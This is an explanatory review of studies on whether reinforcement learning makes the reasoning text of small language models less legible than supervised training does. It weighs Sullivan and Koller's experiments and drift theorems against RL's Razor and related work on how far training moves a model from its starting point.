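Sullivan and Koller compared two ways of training the same models to isolate the effect of the training method. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In supervised training, the models imitated solutions written by people. In reinforcement learning, which used DAPO, the models received a reward only for the final answer. After searching for the best settings, the researchers ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

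To measure legibility, the researchers cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had their three chat models guess the writer's answer from each fragment alone. They plotted how often the guesses matched that answer, then calculated the area between the curves for the two kinds of training. In the lower four rows of the table, a negative number means that the reinforcement-trained text was less legible than the supervised text.

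| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

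For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning produced text that outside readers found harder to follow. The difference remained when the researchers compared versions of the models with similar accuracy, which they did because wrong reasoning might be harder to predict. Separate runs of the same model also had more trouble following one another's reasoning. For Qwen, the chat models found the two kinds of text almost equally easy to follow, and separate runs understood one another better after reinforcement learning.

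Sullivan and Koller think the difference comes from what each model could already do. The base models often answered a problem correctly, then kept going and invented another. The training program graded only the last answer, so it marked these responses wrong. The first row of the table therefore also counts correct first answers. By this measure, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, while Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. About two thirds of Qwen's apparent improvement came from learning to stop.

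The effect may be small. The paper gives the areas without units, but they probably come from adding up the differences at the ten cut-off points, because otherwise Qwen's 0.56 would require a huge difference even at the early cut-offs, where readers can hardly guess the answer. If so, −0.24 means that readers of Llama's text matched its answer about 2 or 3 percentage points less often on average, with larger differences near the end.

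The comparison also has no measurement from before training. The supervised models learned to imitate one set of human solutions, which would explain why outsiders could follow them and why separate runs resembled one another. Reinforcement learning may have made the text of Llama and Gemma less legible, or the text may have been just as clumsy before. Testing the models before reinforcement learning with the same readers would show which is true.

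The printed examples are only mildly strange. One Llama model worked out "2 fewer than 25" as "2 − 25 = 23", which is false but gives the right number. But a supervised Gemma model wrote "10 − 15 = 5", so such mistakes don't require reinforcement learning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nothing in their experiment was as illegible as some text from frontier models.

They did confirm that the models were using the reasoning they wrote. When they replaced a piece of reasoning with one of similar length from another problem, the probability of the original answer fell sharply, by around 0.6 for the reinforcement-trained Llama models. So the listener half of the model was using the words themselves, not just the extra computation time.

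The experiment provides no evidence for or against a KL penalty. Sullivan and Koller do not list a KL coefficient among the settings they tried for each method, and DAPO as published has no KL penalty.

### Three theorems about drift and reward

The paper also proves three theorems, using its definition of drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model. They cover any sequence of models in which each does at least as well as the one before:

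1. If the sequence only has to keep its expected reward from falling, drift has no upper limit.
2. If the sequence only has to keep its fit to a fixed set of supervised examples from getting worse, drift has a finite upper limit.
3. Whatever limit a developer places on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proof of the first theorem uses a sequence of models that increasingly write the least human-like text possible, followed by the correct answer. Their reward rises while their drift grows without bound. The theorem shows that such a sequence exists, but it doesn't show that any training algorithm would follow it. The limit in the second theorem is finite but can be enormous, since it depends on the text that is most underrepresented in the examples compared with human language. The examples also don't have to be human text.

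Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion from the third theorem, that developers must accept more drift to keep improving models. But their measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning:

$$\mathrm{LD}=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(z,y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)$$

Growing certainty about a correct answer therefore counts as drift. Suppose that people answer a question correctly 90% of the time whatever reasoning they write, and that a model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do. The only difference is how often its answer is correct:

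| Model's probability of a correct answer | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

Perfect accuracy would make drift infinite, even though the reasoning text is unchanged. The example also shows how little we can infer from the theorem about the size of the trade-off. With drift limited to 1.06 nats, the model loses one correct answer in a million, but the theorem would also hold if it lost half of them.

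Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept writing human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, but answered correctly, it would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, and its words would have changed their meaning. This is a reasonable point, but the model could instead write what people who solve the problem write. Suppose that 10% of people solve it, and that the model writes what they write 99% of the time and one of the common wrong solutions otherwise. Every response is then something a person might have written, with its ordinary meaning, but the drift is 3.8 nats because the model has made most human responses rare.

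The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. A KL penalty usually measures divergence in the opposite direction, and there a model can drop all the wrong solutions at a finite price. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the smallest divergence that allows perfect accuracy is

$$\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

For $p=10\%$, this is 2.3 nats. A looser limit would not raise the reward further, so the third theorem does not hold for the usual KL penalty.

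The theorem's warning applies more strongly to problems that almost nobody can solve, because there is hardly any correct human reasoning to imitate. Sullivan and Koller plan experiments to measure how much accuracy a developer would lose by insisting on readable text, but they did not run any. They cite the slight drop in performance from DeepSeek's language reward as consistent with their result, but Wang and colleagues' gradual method shows that such drops can depend on the training schedule.

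### Why reinforcement learning often stays close

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does, even without a KL penalty. This seems to conflict with all of the above.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with both reinforcement learning and supervised training and with dozens of settings. They then tested the resulting models on unrelated tasks. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities almost unchanged, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

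The best predictor of how much a model forgot was its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment with handwritten digits. In that experiment, a network had to classify digits as odd or even, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the researchers could work out which perfect solution was closest to the original network. Supervised training on labels from that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from keeping the model close to the original.

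Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original because the model learns from its own responses, so it can only come to produce more often what it already produces sometimes. Supervised training can pull it towards text it would never have written. To check this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own responses kept it closer to the original, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

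They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on right-or-wrong rewards leads to the perfectly accurate model with the smallest divergence from the starting model. This is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which is also what a KL penalty produces when beta is very small, so ordinary English would stay ordinary. The proof assumes that if a network can represent two models, it can also represent any mixture of them, which is not generally true of neural networks. Real training also uses a limited number of samples, so chance can still favour one of two equally effective wordings.

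*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In a simplified mathematical model, however, reinforcement learning could cause more forgetting when the starting distribution had a single peak instead of several.

### Familiar tasks and new ones

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies measured different things. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far a model moved from its own starting point, while Sullivan and Koller tested whether outsiders could read the resulting text. Training a model to imitate human solutions can move it far from its starting point and make its text easier to read. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a Qwen model in all their language experiments, and Qwen was the only model family in which Sullivan and Koller found no loss of legibility.

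Sullivan and Koller suggest that the other findings differ because the tasks differ in novelty. When a model can already solve a problem, the easiest way to improve is to solve it more reliably, which doesn't require its language to change. When it can't, it has to discover new behaviour, and it may start using language in new ways in the process because clear wording isn't rewarded.

The formula for the smallest divergence supports the first half of this idea. Perfect accuracy requires at least 0.5 nats of divergence from the base model on a problem that the base model solves 61% of the time, 3.5 nats on one it solves 3% of the time, and 13.8 nats on one it solves one time in a million. Even a method that always finds the nearest solution must therefore diverge more on a new task. The extra divergence leaves more room for strange language but doesn't necessarily produce it.

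Chance may explain why separate runs of Llama and Gemma became harder for one another to read, though nobody has tested this. Sullivan and Koller's models wrote 64 or 128 responses to each problem before an update. With 128 responses and a success rate of 61%, about 78 would be correct, and their odd phrasings would largely average out. With a success rate of 3%, only about four would be correct, and training would reinforce whatever quirks those four shared. Another run would start from a different four and could pick up different quirks.

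Gemma had the lowest success rate of the three models, but its text lost less legibility than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller argue that if a task is too hard, correct answers are so rare that the model receives few useful updates and hardly changes. Drift would then be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which a model can't yet do but can learn. Three models and one set of problems are too few to confirm this pattern. The task was familiar only to Qwen, so any other difference between Qwen and the other two models could also explain the result. Training a single model on both familiar and new tasks, with and without a KL penalty, would be a better test.
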